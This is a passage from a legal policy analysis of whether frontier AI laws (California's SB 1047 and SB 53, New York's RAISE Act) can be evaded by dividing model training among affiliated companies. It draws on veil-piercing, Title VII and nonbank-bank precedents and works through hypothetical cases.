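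Courts have ruled both ways on whether a regulatory duty on one company extends to another. Thompson cites a 1971 decision that restrictions on telephone companies also applied to affiliates that were not telephone companies. In a 1975 Mississippi case, a statute required applicants for an insurance licence to disclose their shareholders, but the court held that an applicant did not have to disclose its parent's shareholders.

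The first case that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite on veil piercing, *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), is about a business split into small companies. A New York taxi owner had divided a fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. A pedestrian injured by one of the cabs sued both the owner and the cab's company. New York's highest court held that splitting up the fleet was not enough to make the owner personally liable, and dismissed the claim against the owner as first pleaded. If a court took the same view of ParentCo, proof that the group had divided its spending among three companies would not be enough by itself to pierce the veil.

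Even a successful veil-piercing case may come too late. The duties in a frontier AI law typically apply before or at a model's release, while a court usually decides whether to pierce the veil only after someone has suffered harm or a regulator has sought a penalty. The clause on disregarding corporate formalities in California's vetoed SB 1047 also concerned liability.

### Substantive consolidation

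When related companies go bankrupt, a court normally keeps their estates separate, so each company's creditors can claim only against that company's assets. In substantive consolidation, the court instead combines the companies' assets and debts and cancels what they owe each other.

Ball and Ramakrishnan cite *In re Owens Corning* (2005), in which a federal appeals court set a demanding test for this remedy. Either the companies disregarded their separateness so much before filing for bankruptcy that creditors relied on this and treated them as one, or their affairs are so scrambled after the filing that separating them would hurt every creditor. The court refused to consolidate Owens Corning, a maker of building materials, with its subsidiaries. Its banks had obtained guarantees from the subsidiaries individually, and consolidation would have made those guarantees worthless.

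The remedy could matter to people with claims against an insolvent TuneCo if ParentCo were also bankrupt, but it can't be used to decide whether a solvent group has passed a spending threshold.

### The integrated enterprise test

Labour law has almost exactly the test that Ball and Ramakrishnan need. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal law on unions, declined to hear disputes at radio stations with gross receipts below $100,000 a year. But if several nominally separate companies formed an integrated enterprise, the Board added up their receipts. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this approach in *Radio Union v. Broadcast Service* (1965) and listed the criteria: interrelated operations, common management, common ownership and centralised control of labour relations.

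ParentCo's group would probably meet an AI version of this test, since the companies work on the same model and have the same owner. Instead of looking at control of labour relations, a regulator could ask whether ParentCo's managers make the training and release decisions for all three companies. If they do, the regulator would count the companies' combined spending of $1.8 billion.

However, the Board had set the $100,000 threshold itself. It had chosen not to use all of its jurisdiction over employers, so it could also choose how to measure them. A regulator enforcing a $1 billion threshold set by a legislature might not have that freedom.

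Courts have been less willing to count affiliated companies together when Congress set the threshold. Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work, applies only to employers with at least 15 employees. In 2020 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a race discrimination claim against a car dealership that had fewer than 15 employees on its own but more than 15 with its affiliates. Shawe Rosenthal's *Shared Services Does Not Necessarily Make Affiliated Companies a Single Title VII Employer* recounts that the dealerships had the same owner, shared a website, held social events together and bought extensive services from the owner's management company. The court acknowledged that the overlap was substantial but refused to treat them as a single employer.

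The court relied on its 1999 decision in *Papa v. Katy Industries*, in which it had declined to use the labour board's four criteria for this purpose. (Several other appeals courts still use them.) Under *Papa*, affiliation can cost a small employer its exemption in three situations:

- The conditions for piercing the veil are present.
- The enterprise split itself into companies below the minimum size for the express purpose of avoiding the discrimination laws.
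- The parent directed the discriminatory act, practice or policy.

The rule on deliberate splitting closely fits the $1.8 billion manoeuvre, but a regulator would have to prove why ParentCo created TuneCo. ParentCo could say it wanted to attract specialist staff or outside investors, and the regulator would need internal documents to show otherwise. The rule on directing the act might be more useful. If ParentCo's managers decided when TuneCo released a model and what tests it ran first, the regulator would not have to prove ParentCo's purpose in creating TuneCo.

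Foley & Lardner's *Seventh Circuit Respects Corporate Formalities in Assessing Title VII Coverage* explains that Congress created the exemption because it thought learning and following the discrimination laws might be too burdensome for small enterprises. That concern hardly applies to a company that can use its parent's lawyers. But the Seventh Circuit declined to combine the dealerships even though they shared an owner and a management company, so a legislature that wants affiliates added together would do better to say so in the law.

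### Control tests in banking

The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 gives the Federal Reserve authority over "any company which has control over any bank". Under the current definition, a company controls a bank if it has at least 25% of any class of voting shares or can choose a majority of the directors. A company also has control if the Federal Reserve finds, after notice and the opportunity for a hearing, that the company exercises a controlling influence over the bank's management or policies.

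The banking test would settle some of the cases that California's AI law leaves open by not defining control. Under that test, a developer that held 40% of the voting shares in a fine-tuning company would control it. A developer that held no shares but supplied the money and computers might also control it, if the regulator found that this gave it a controlling influence. ParentCo would control TuneCo because it owns all of it.

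American company law has no general definition of a corporate group that an AI statute could adopt. *Corporate Family Matters* (Chatman, 2021) criticises this absence and proposes treating companies as a family if they share ownership or management and operate for the parent's purposes. TuneCo would count as family under this test, but the proposal concerns what companies disclose to investors and how they handle conflicts of interest. It would not combine their spending when applying a regulatory threshold.

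Chatman's examples also weaken the claim that evasion would be obvious. Live Nation, the concert company that owns Ticketmaster, has 739 entities, including a Delaware company whose internal structure is not public. A new research subsidiary would not look suspicious in a group like that. A regulator would notice the transfer of a whole training programme more easily than a gradual shift of staff and expenses over several years.

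If ParentCo controls TuneCo, the law must also set out how to add up their spending. Suppose ParentCo spends $600 million on its own research and pays TuneCo another $300 million, which TuneCo spends on computing. The group has spent $900 million on research, but adding the two companies' expenses gives $1.2 billion because it counts the $300 million twice. A spending rule for groups would need to exclude payments between members, as consolidated financial accounts do.

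### How owners of a single bank escaped the 1956 Act

The Bank Holding Company Act shows that a law with a good test for control can still have a gap elsewhere. Congress passed the Act to prevent a few companies from controlling too much of the country's commercial banking, and to limit combinations of banking with other kinds of business. As first written, it applied only to companies that controlled at least two banks, so a company with one bank was exempt, however large the bank was.

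In the late 1960s, some of the country's largest banks took advantage of this. A bank would create a holding company and become its only banking subsidiary, and the holding company could enter businesses that were closed to the bank. First National City Bank of New York, now Citibank, reorganised in this way in 1968. Congress extended the Act to owners of a single bank in 1970, 14 years after passing it.

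The exemption had a plausible purpose, since the owner of one small-town bank posed little risk of concentrating the industry. But Congress had used the number of banks a company owned as a proxy for its size and power, and the proxy failed once large banks had a reason to reorganise to qualify for the exemption. If developers that only fine-tune were exempt, large AI companies could reorganise in the same way.

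### Nonbank banks and the Dimension Financial decision

The 1970 amendments that closed this gap also helped to open another. The original Act defined a bank as any national bank, state bank, savings bank or trust company. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, this definition unintentionally covered industrial banks, which offered limited checking services. The Federal Reserve saw no policy reason to regulate them under the Act, so in 1966 Congress limited the definition to institutions whose depositors had a legal right to withdraw their money on demand. In 1970 it narrowed the definition again, to institutions that also made commercial loans.

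Each change exempted institutions that seemed harmless. Together they let a company own something very like a bank and avoid the Act, as long as the institution gave up either feature. Some institutions offered interest-bearing accounts on which customers could write checks, but kept a right to demand notice before a withdrawal. They almost never used that right, but because of it depositors had no legal right to their money on demand. Others offered ordinary checking accounts and made no commercial loans, though they might buy companies' short-term debt on the open market. Lawyers and regulators called both kinds "nonbank banks".

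The needs of one institution may have prompted the 1970 exemption. The Supreme Court held that this made no difference, because Congress had exempted every institution that fit the statute's wording. A legislature that adjusts a definition in an AI law to help one sympathetic developer would likewise risk exempting every other developer that fits the new wording.

From 1980, insurers, securities firms and industrial companies bought many such institutions. *High Court Ruling Is Major Victory for Non-Bank Banks* (1987), in the Los Angeles Times, lists the retailer J.C. Penney and the conglomerate Gulf & Western among those entering the business. Dimension Financial, part of a savings association in Kansas, proposed to open 31 nonbank banks in 25 states, according to *Supreme Court Ruling Gives Major Boost to 'Non-Bank' Banking*, also in the Los Angeles Times.

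In 1984 the Federal Reserve tried to close the gap by regulation. It redefined demand deposits to include money that a bank paid out on demand "as a matter of practice", even if the depositor had no legal right to immediate payment. It also redefined commercial loans to include purchases of companies' short-term debt and almost any loan other than a personal one. It argued that nonbank banks had an unfair advantage over regulated competitors, mixed banking with commerce and undermined limits on banking across state lines.

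Dimension and others challenged the rule, and a federal appeals court set it aside. The Justice Department argued in its Supreme Court brief, *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System v. Dimension Financial Corporation* (1985), that the new definitions were inconsistent with the plain language of the Act. The Treasury also opposed the Federal Reserve.

In January 1986 the Supreme Court ruled against the Federal Reserve without dissent. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the Fed's expertise did not allow it to interpret a "legal right" as something that happened as a matter of practice. The Court accepted that there were good reasons to regulate institutions that did the same work as banks. But Congress had defined banking by specific transactions, not by function, and only Congress could correct the definition.

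The Federal Reserve also relied on a section of the Act that let it issue regulations to "prevent evasions". The Court answered in a footnote that this power allowed the Federal Reserve to police "within the boundaries of the Act", but not to change those boundaries. The same reasoning could limit an AI regulator. If a statute covered any entity that spent more than $1 billion and gave the regulator a general power to prevent evasion, ParentCo could argue that the power applied only to companies already above that threshold, which would exclude TuneCo, its sister and ParentCo itself.

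An AI regulator might have a somewhat better case than the Federal Reserve did, because "entity" is a looser term than "legal right" and a court might accept that it can mean a group of companies under common control. But courts now defer less to federal agencies. In 1986 the Supreme Court applied its *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, and the Federal Reserve still lost because the Court found no ambiguity. The Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so a federal AI regulator would have to persuade a judge that its reading of "entity" was the best one.

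The Federal Reserve's earlier decisions had weakened its position. In the 1970s it had repeatedly treated institutions that bought debt on the open market as outside the definition, and in a 1977 decision it had said that Congress should decide whether to regulate such "near-banks". The Federal Reserve told the Court that it had only chosen not to use its full authority when the risk of evasion seemed low, but the Court noted that the Federal Reserve had not said so in those decisions. If an AI regulator told the first few fine-tuning subsidiaries that the law did not apply to them, it could expect later ones to cite those statements in court.

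The nonbank banks also support the prediction that evasion by a few large companies would be obvious. Dimension openly asked for permission to open 31 of them, the Federal Reserve described in detail how they avoided the Act, and the Supreme Court agreed that their accounts generally served the same purpose as ordinary checking accounts. None of this gave the regulator the power to act. Visibility may deter a developer that fears bad publicity and may help persuade a legislature, but it does not give a regulator power over a company that the legal definition excludes.

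### The 1987 statute and the cost of waiting

The ruling also affected the limits on interstate banking. U.S. Trust, a New York bank holding company, owned a nonbank bank in Florida. State regulators and bankers argued that this violated a separate limit on buying banks in other states. A federal appeals court held that if the Federal Reserve could not regulate nonbank banks as banks, it could not stop them from spreading across state lines. A Justice Department brief quotes the court as leaving it to Congress to decide whether to bring nonbank banks "inside the regulatory pale". The decision still stood in April 1987.

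That August, Congress passed the Competitive Equality Banking Act, which expanded the definition of a bank to include any bank with federal deposit insurance, as well as any institution that both took demand deposits and made commercial loans. The new definition was much harder to avoid because, while an institution could easily stop making commercial loans, few depositors would leave their savings in a bank without insurance.

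The gap had existed for 17 years by then, though companies had used it heavily for only about seven. More than three years had passed since the Federal Reserve issued its rule. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, had prepared a briefing paper on nonbank banks in the summer of 1985, but Congress renewed its interest only after the Supreme Court ruled.

If a regulator's rule on affiliates failed in court after two years and a legislature needed another 18 months to replace it, TuneCo could release several generations of models in the meantime. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 came out.

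Delay also gave the companies that had used the gap an interest in keeping it. The 1987 statute let existing nonbank banks stay with their owners, under restrictions that included a 7% limit on annual asset growth. It also exempted certain industrial banks, some of which carmakers and other commercial companies still own. A legislature that closed an AI gap late would face similar demands from fine-tuning subsidiaries with products already on the market. A growth limit is also harder to design for a model that anyone can copy.

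A legislature can avoid much of this delay by giving the regulator express authority to decide which companies count as one developer. In 1986 the Supreme Court objected that the Federal Reserve had changed a boundary that Congress had fixed. If the statute says that a developer includes the companies it controls, and lets the regulator define control and update the definition, a regulator that adds TuneCo's spending to ParentCo's is applying the boundary the legislature drew.

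## California's vetoed SB 1047 and the first draft of New York's RAISE Act

Before California and New York enacted their current AI laws, legislators in both states worked on bills that would have gone further. Both bills would have required courts to hold affiliated companies liable together in some circumstances, and each had its own rule for models made from other models. Neither would have let a regulator decide which companies count as one developer.

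SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), passed both houses in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September over concerns that it could stifle innovation. According to Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025), SB 1047 inspired New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced in March 2025. Legislators revised the RAISE Act before passing it and replaced nearly all of it in 2026, so the March text, like SB 1047, is now only drafting history.

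### How SB 1047 treated fine-tuned models

SB 1047 placed its duties on the developer of a "covered model". A company could become one in two ways:

- by training a model with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million
- by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million

A company that fine-tuned this heavily created a new covered model and owed the full set of duties for it, including a written safety protocol, the ability to shut the model down, a risk assessment before release and annual audits. Lighter fine-tuning produced a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer remained responsible. That developer had to take reasonable care to prevent both its own model and the derivatives from causing mass casualties or comparable harm.

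This made light fine-tuning in a subsidiary fairly pointless. If ParentCo's original model was covered, ParentCo was still responsible for a version that TuneCo had modified slightly. Passing the model along a chain of sister companies would not have helped much, because the model remained a derivative of ParentCo's if a court counted each company's work separately, and eventually became a new covered model with its own developer if the court added the work together.

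Heavy fine-tuning would have been more useful to a group that wanted to shift responsibility. If TuneCo had used 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune ParentCo's covered model, TuneCo would have become the developer of the resulting model. ParentCo would still have owed duties for the original, and its safety protocol would have had to consider whether someone could use that model to create a dangerous new one. But the main duties for the version released to the public would have fallen on a company with annual revenue of $10 million.

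### The Assembly committee's criticism

In early June 2024 the bill had a much wider gap. It exempted derivatives from most of its requirements and counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, whoever held it, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out in its 2024 analysis. A developer could train a model, copy it to different hardware and claim the exemption for the copy, so ParentCo would not have needed a subsidiary. That version also excluded any "application developer using sourced models" from the definition of a developer, which might have described TuneCo. The committee's amendments removed the exclusion and made developers responsible for derivatives as well as their original models.

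The amendments also changed how much fine-tuning made a model count as a new one. The earlier text set the amount at 25% of the computation used to train the original model. The amendments changed this to a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations, which is about 30% of the original computation for a model just over the 10^26 threshold but only 3% for a model trained with 10^27 operations.

The committee doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model would stay safe after someone else had fine-tuned it that much. It cited leaked specifications, which suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI's customer guidance indicated that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. By these estimates, the original training used about 65 million times as much data as the fine-tuning that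 could begin to change the model.

The comparison is rough, because the leak might be unreliable, as the committee warned, and a change in behaviour may be as harmless as a new writing style. But the gap is so large that even if either figure were off by a factor of ten, the threshold would still be a poor measure of when a model's behaviour changes. The committee's remedy was to let a state agency update the computation thresholds from 2027.

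The California Chamber of Commerce objected more broadly that developers might be liable for "downstream uses over which they have no control", and that this would discourage them from releasing models openly. It wanted the user who intended the harm to be liable instead. Both criticisms are strongest when a stranger does the fine-tuning. ParentCo controls TuneCo, so a rule that kept ParentCo responsible however much TuneCo fine-tuned the model would avoid most of the unfairness.

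### A gap created by the $10 million condition

The final text of SB 1047 applied the $10 million condition to derivatives as well as to new covered models. On a literal reading, a model that someone had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, for $10 million or less, was neither a derivative nor a new covered model. This would have been true of most fine-tuned models.

This was probably a drafting mistake. A July summary by Foley & Lardner (2024) gives no minimum cost for fine-tuned derivatives, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists further amendments on August 19 and 22, so legislators probably added the minimum in August. Even the legal blog Inside Global Tech got the definition wrong, describing a fine-tuned derivative as one made with *at least* 3 × 10^25 operations, although the definition covered models made with no more than that.

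The condition was apparently meant to reassure small companies. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, said the bill would not apply to anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, provided they did not also train one or rent out a very large computer cluster. But the definition of "developer" already protected those companies, so repeating the $10 million figure in the definition of a derivative did nothing more for them. It also let the original developer argue that it was not responsible for their versions.

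A court might have fixed the flaw in the text by treating a lightly fine-tuned model as still "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, with its original trainer as the developer. But ParentCo could have replied that this reading made the category of derivatives almost redundant.

The $10 million condition also weakened the committee's remedy, because the agency could change the computation threshold but not the cost threshold. Both bills paired 10^26 operations with $100 million, which implies a price of $1 million per 10^24 operations. At that price, $10 million buys 10^25 operations, so lowering the fine-tuning threshold below 10^25 would have had no effect. Fine-tuning on 200,000 tokens would cost less than $2 at the same cost per token as a $100 million training run.

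### The corporate formalities clause

Section 1423 of the March 2025 text, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and impose joint and several liability on affiliated companies in certain cases. Joint and several liability means that the state can collect the whole amount from any one of them. The court had to find both that:

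- the affiliates, in developing their corporate structure, "took steps to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability"
- as a result, the structure would frustrate recovery of penalties, damages or injunctive relief

The final text of SB 1047 had the same clause in section 22606, almost word for word. The New York drafters seem to have copied it without fully adapting it. The clause refers to recovering damages, which California's attorney general could have sought under SB 1047, but New York's section 1423 allowed only penalties and court orders.

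The clause would have been easier to use than ordinary veil piercing because the state would not have had to show fraud or complete domination of TuneCo. It also covered sister companies, and a court that found both conditions met would have had to apply it.

#### Steps taken purposely and unreasonably

Every owner who sets up a limited company limits liability on purpose, so the word "unreasonably", which the bill did not define, has to separate ordinary companies from abusive ones. A court would probably have asked whether TuneCo had enough money or insurance for the risks it took on, and whether it had any function besides absorbing claims. If ParentCo had given TuneCo adequate insurance and a real business, the state might have lost on this point even with an email proving ParentCo's purpose.

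The steps also had to occur "in the development of the corporate structure". If ParentCo created TuneCo to hold a risky model, that condition is easy to meet. But if ParentCo had bought TuneCo years earlier for its medical software and only later moved fine-tuning there, it could argue that it had reassigned work within an existing structure. The state would have to reply that a structure continues to develop as its owner moves assets and staff within it.

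#### Recovery frustrated as a result

The state also had to show that the structure would stop it from recovering what it was owed. The March draft set the maximum penalty at 5% of the total compute cost of the developer's frontier models, rising to 15% for later violations. If ParentCo's training run in case A cost $200 million, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. ParentCo, with revenue of $2 billion, could pay either, so the clause would not apply if ParentCo committed the violation.

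The clause matters if TuneCo owes the penalty. A $10 million penalty would equal TuneCo's entire annual revenue, and it probably couldn't pay $30 million. A court could then order ParentCo to pay.

The clause's effect on injunctions is less clear. Suppose a court ordered TuneCo to withdraw a dangerous model, but ParentCo held another copy and released that instead. The corporate structure would have frustrated the order. Joint and several liability is mainly a way to collect money, so the court would have had to read "disregard corporate formalities" as permission to bind ParentCo directly.

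#### Why the clause does not widen coverage

A court can apply the clause only after finding a violation, and only a company with duties under the bill can commit one. The clause did not change the definitions of "large developer" or "frontier model". Its stated purpose was to carry out the intent of "this section", meaning the section on violations and penalties, not the whole Act.

If ParentCo and TuneCo split their training so that neither was a large developer, neither would have to adopt a safety protocol or report incidents. The state would then have no penalty to recover, so the corporate structure could not obstruct its recovery. The Federal Reserve's power to prevent evasions of banking law had the same limit.

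The clause could still have influenced a group that was already covered. If ParentCo knew it might have to pay TuneCo's penalties, it would have had more reason to supervise TuneCo's testing. But it would not have had to publish anything about TuneCo's models before their release.

### "Group of persons acting in concert"

Both bills also defined "person" in a way that might have widened coverage. The definition listed companies, partnerships and associations, and ended with any other "nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". The March draft defined a large developer as a person that had trained a frontier model costing more than $5 million and had spent over $100 million in total on computation for frontier models. If ParentCo and TuneCo acted in concert, a court could treat them as one person and combine their operations and their spending.

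The facts fit this reading well because the two companies follow a common plan. The state would not have to prove that ParentCo set up TuneCo to avoid the law.

But the phrase comes at the end of a long list, and a court might read it as covering informal groups with no legal personality, not as treating two corporations that are each already a "person" as one. The formalities clause would have supported that narrower reading, because it expressly mentions "affiliated entities", which suggests that the drafters named affiliates when they wanted to include them. Neither bill specified which member of a group acting in concert had to publish the protocol or sign a report.

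### Distilled models and transferred rights

SB 1047 did not mention distillation. A distilled student is not a copy of its teacher, so it was not a derivative under the bill, and TuneCo could have distilled ParentCo's model for ParentCo instead of fine-tuning it. The RAISE draft closed much of this gap. It counted a model as a frontier model if its developer had produced it by "knowledge distillation" from a model above the 10^26 and $100 million thresholds, regardless of how much computation the student used.

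The definition of knowledge distillation was fairly narrow, covering only supervised learning in which a larger model, or its output, helps to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". A student as large as its teacher did not count, and a specialist student that matched its teacher only in, say, chemistry might not have counted either. The teacher also had to qualify as a frontier model through its own training, so if TuneCo distilled ParentCo's model and a sister company then distilled TuneCo's, the sister company's model did not qualify.

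Classifying the student as a frontier model also did not make TuneCo a large developer. If TuneCo spent $6 million on distillation, it exceeded the $5 million threshold for a single model but fell far short of the $100 million threshold for total spending. The bill's duties applied only to large developers, so TuneCo could have released a frontier model without being subject to them, unless a court treated it and ParentCo as one person.

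TuneCo could also become a large developer under the rule on transferred rights. If a developer transferred "full intellectual property rights" in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none for itself, the recipient became the large developer and owed the duties from then on. This made sense for a sale between unrelated parties, where control of the model passes to the buyer.

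The same rule would have let ParentCo choose which company in its group owed the duties. ParentCo could transfer every right to TuneCo and lose little, because it would still own TuneCo and receive the profits. Or it could keep the duties itself by retaining a single right, such as permission to use the model internally. The formalities clause would have been most useful after a full transfer, when a company with few assets owed penalties based on the cost of a very large training run. A neighbouring provision would have voided contracts that made someone accept a developer's liability in exchange for access to its products, so ParentCo could not have used a licence to pass its own liability to TuneCo instead.

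### Which provisions survived

Most objections to the RAISE Act concerned its effect on small companies. A representative of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called it "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups". Mowshowitz replied in *RTFB the RAISE Act* that none of those companies would have to do anything, because the bill applied only to developers with more than $100 million in training costs. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also circulated a memo against the bill.

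| Provision | RAISE, March 2025 | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalities clause | Yes | No | No |
| Distilled models | Yes | Only if they cost over $5 million | No |
| Transfer of duties with full rights | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Acting in concert" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first revised version from the New York State Senate, S6953-A, still contained the formalities clause. The next version, S6953-B, removed it and was the one that passed. That revision also removed annual audits and protections for employees who report risks, so legislators may have dropped the clause as part of a general narrowing. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the narrowing as an attempt to avoid the opposition that SB 1047 had met. None of the objections quoted above was about corporate structure.

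The new version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), also let a large developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a harm or violation. ParentCo could have used this to blame TuneCo, whereas under the March draft a court might have made ParentCo pay for TuneCo's violation.

The $5 million minimum for distilled models addressed a concern that the bill would cover trivial projects. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post gave the example of a hedge fund that had spent $100 million on specialised models and whose intern then distilled a frontier model for a few hundred dollars. The March draft would probably have exempted that fund anyway, since it counted only spending on frontier models, but the minimum made the exemption clearer.

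Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it. Under part of the agreement, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a developer reporting an incident could explain the limits of its knowledge if an "unaffiliated third party" had modified the model. ParentCo could not have used this allowance for a model that its affiliate TuneCo had modified. The amending bill that the New York State Senate (2026) introduced in January did not include this distinction between affiliated and unaffiliated fine-tuners.

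That bill repealed the whole article and replaced it with one modelled on California's law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the change removed the rule on distilled models. The bill also removed the rule on transferred rights.

### Cases A and B under the two bills

At $1 million per 10^24 operations, ParentCo's training costs $200 million and TuneCo's fine-tuning costs $6 million in case A. In case B, the training costs $90 million and the fine-tuning costs $20 million.

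| | SB 1047, final text | RAISE Act, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: ParentCo | Covered | Covered |
| Case A: TuneCo | Not covered | Not covered, unless it receives full rights |
| Case B: each company alone | Not covered | Not covered |
| Case B: both, if acting in concert | Arguably covered | Arguably covered |

In case A, the uncertainty is about TuneCo's version of the model. SB 1047 should have made ParentCo responsible for it as a derivative, but the fine-tuning cost only $6 million, so the version falls into the gap that the $10 million condition created.

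The RAISE draft had no separate rule for fine-tuning. TuneCo's version would probably count as a frontier model because of the computation behind it, but TuneCo has not spent enough to be a large developer. The state's best argument would have been that ParentCo "deployed" the model when it gave TuneCo access, since deploying included making a model available to third parties for modification. ParentCo would strengthen that argument by insisting that TuneCo was a separate company, since this would make TuneCo look more like a third party. ParentCo could answer that the bill exempted access needed for training or developing the model, but that would concede that TuneCo's work was part of the model's development and make it harder to deny that the two companies were acting in concert.

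In case B, SB 1047's rule for heavy fine-tuning could not apply, however much computation TuneCo used, because it required starting from a covered model, and ParentCo's smaller model was not one. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a covered model or a derivative of one, so TuneCo's work was not legally fine-tuning, and the state could have called it a continuation of the original training. The combined 1.1 × 10^26 operations and $110 million would then have passed both thresholds, but neither company reached them alone, so the state would still have had to rely on the words "acting in concert". The RAISE draft leads to the same result, because only the companies' combined spending exceeds $100 million.

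Even that result depends on the price of computing. If the price fell by 10%, the combined training in case B would cost $99 million, and neither bill would apply. If it fell by half, ParentCo's own run in case A would cost exactly $100 million, which is not above the threshold. The Assembly committee recognised this weakness in SB 1047 and noted that correcting the cost threshold might take another act of the legislature.

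## The laws California and New York enacted

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in amended form on March 27, 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York copied California's main definitions almost word for word, so a gap for TuneCo in one state probably exists in the other. Both laws add up the revenue of affiliated companies, but neither has a rule for adding up their computation.

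### A revenue test for the group and a computation test for the person

A company has duties under either law only if it is a "frontier developer". SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines this as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on the model to pass the threshold.

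A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

A frontier developer is "large", and owes many more duties, if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. ParentCo meets this threshold alone, and TuneCo meets it because ParentCo's $2 billion counts toward TuneCo's total. But the threshold applies only to frontier developers, so meeting it does not make TuneCo subject to the law.

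Cooley points out that fine-tuning can push a model across the threshold even if the original training run did not. A single company that did all the training in case B would therefore be a large frontier developer with the full set of duties. The question is whether the group can avoid those duties by splitting the training between two companies.

### Whether TuneCo is a frontier developer in case A

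In case A, both laws clearly cover ParentCo. The version TuneCo releases is probably a frontier model too, because its total of 2.06 × 10^26 operations includes the original run. TuneCo's own status depends on the requirement that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power.

TuneCo would say that it used only 6 × 10^24 operations, or 6% of the threshold, and that ParentCo used the rest. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post that a critic of the bill wrote shortly before it passed, reads the definition this way and concludes that a company with revenue above $500 million could avoid being a large frontier developer by licensing someone else's base model and customising it.

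TuneCo could add that the drafters would have had little reason to mention the person's own computing power if anyone who trained a frontier model qualified. The wider reading would also cover anyone who fine-tuned a freely available frontier model, which fits poorly with the legislature's stated aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

A reader of the post disagreed, asking why the original training run would not count toward a fine-tuner's total. The state could reasonably argue that it does. The law measures a person's computing power against the "technical specifications" of a frontier model, which include the original run, and a "preceding foundation model" need not be the developer's own. The words about the person's use still have a purpose on this reading, because "intends to use" lets the law apply before training has passed the threshold. SB 53 also instructs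 courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, while New York's amended article has no such instruction.

TuneCo's reading is probably the better one. The counting rule determines how much computation went into a model but doesn't change who used that computation, and "preceding" can refer to a developer's own earlier model. The question is unsettled enough, though, that lawyers are cautious. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to assess whether the New York law applies to them, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises "closer assessment". *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, tells a company to check whether its own training exceeds the threshold, which is closer to TuneCo's position.

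### Case B, where neither company reaches 10^26 alone

In case B, ParentCo used 90% of the threshold amount and TuneCo used 20%. The finished model is probably a frontier model, but under TuneCo's reading it has no frontier developer, so nobody owes any duties for it.

The state could pursue TuneCo on the wider reading. It could also pursue ParentCo by arguing that ParentCo "initiated the training" of the model that TuneCo finished. The phrase fits because ParentCo did begin that training, although the drafters probably included it to cover training runs still in progress. But the definition also requires ParentCo to have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations.

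The state's best argument is that ParentCo used TuneCo's computation as well as its own. A developer that trains on rented chips uses them even though another company owns them. If ParentCo leased the chips, chose the data and directed the fine-tuning, the state could argue that ParentCo was the real user. A single plan for 1.1 × 10^26 operations, approved by ParentCo's managers, would be strong evidence for this. But if TuneCo has its own engineers, pays for its own chips and decides how to train, ParentCo can reply that owning a company is different from using its computers.

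When ParentCo decides to divide the work could also matter. If it began the run intending to finish it, and moved the last stage to TuneCo only halfway through, it would have initiated the training with the necessary intention. ParentCo might answer that "intends" refers to its current plans, but a group that divided the work from the start would avoid the dispute.

#### Acting in concert

In New York, the state could also argue that ParentCo and TuneCo are one person because they together used 1.1 × 10^26 operations while acting in concert. The amended text from the New York State Senate keeps the earlier drafts' definition of "person", which includes a "group of persons acting in concert". SB 53's chapter does not define "person". California's vetoed SB 1047 had used the phrase "acting in concert", so ParentCo could argue that the legislature deliberately left it out of SB 53, though the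 drafters may have dropped it while shortening the bill.

In New York, ParentCo would point out that the law defines an affiliate as a "person" that controls, or is controlled by, another person, which implies that a parent and its subsidiary are separate persons. ParentCo could add that the law would not need to combine affiliates' revenue if the whole group were already one person.

The state can answer the last point well. A sister company that sells advertising may have nothing to do with training a model, so the law needs the affiliate rule to count the revenue of companies that are not acting in concert with ParentCo. As under the earlier drafts, the state's main difficulty is that a court might limit the phrase to informal groups.

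| | Each company's own operations | Model's total counts for whoever fine-tunes it | Group acting in concert (New York only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: ParentCo | Large frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Large frontier developer, jointly |
| Case A: TuneCo | Outside the law | Large frontier developer | Large frontier developer, jointly |
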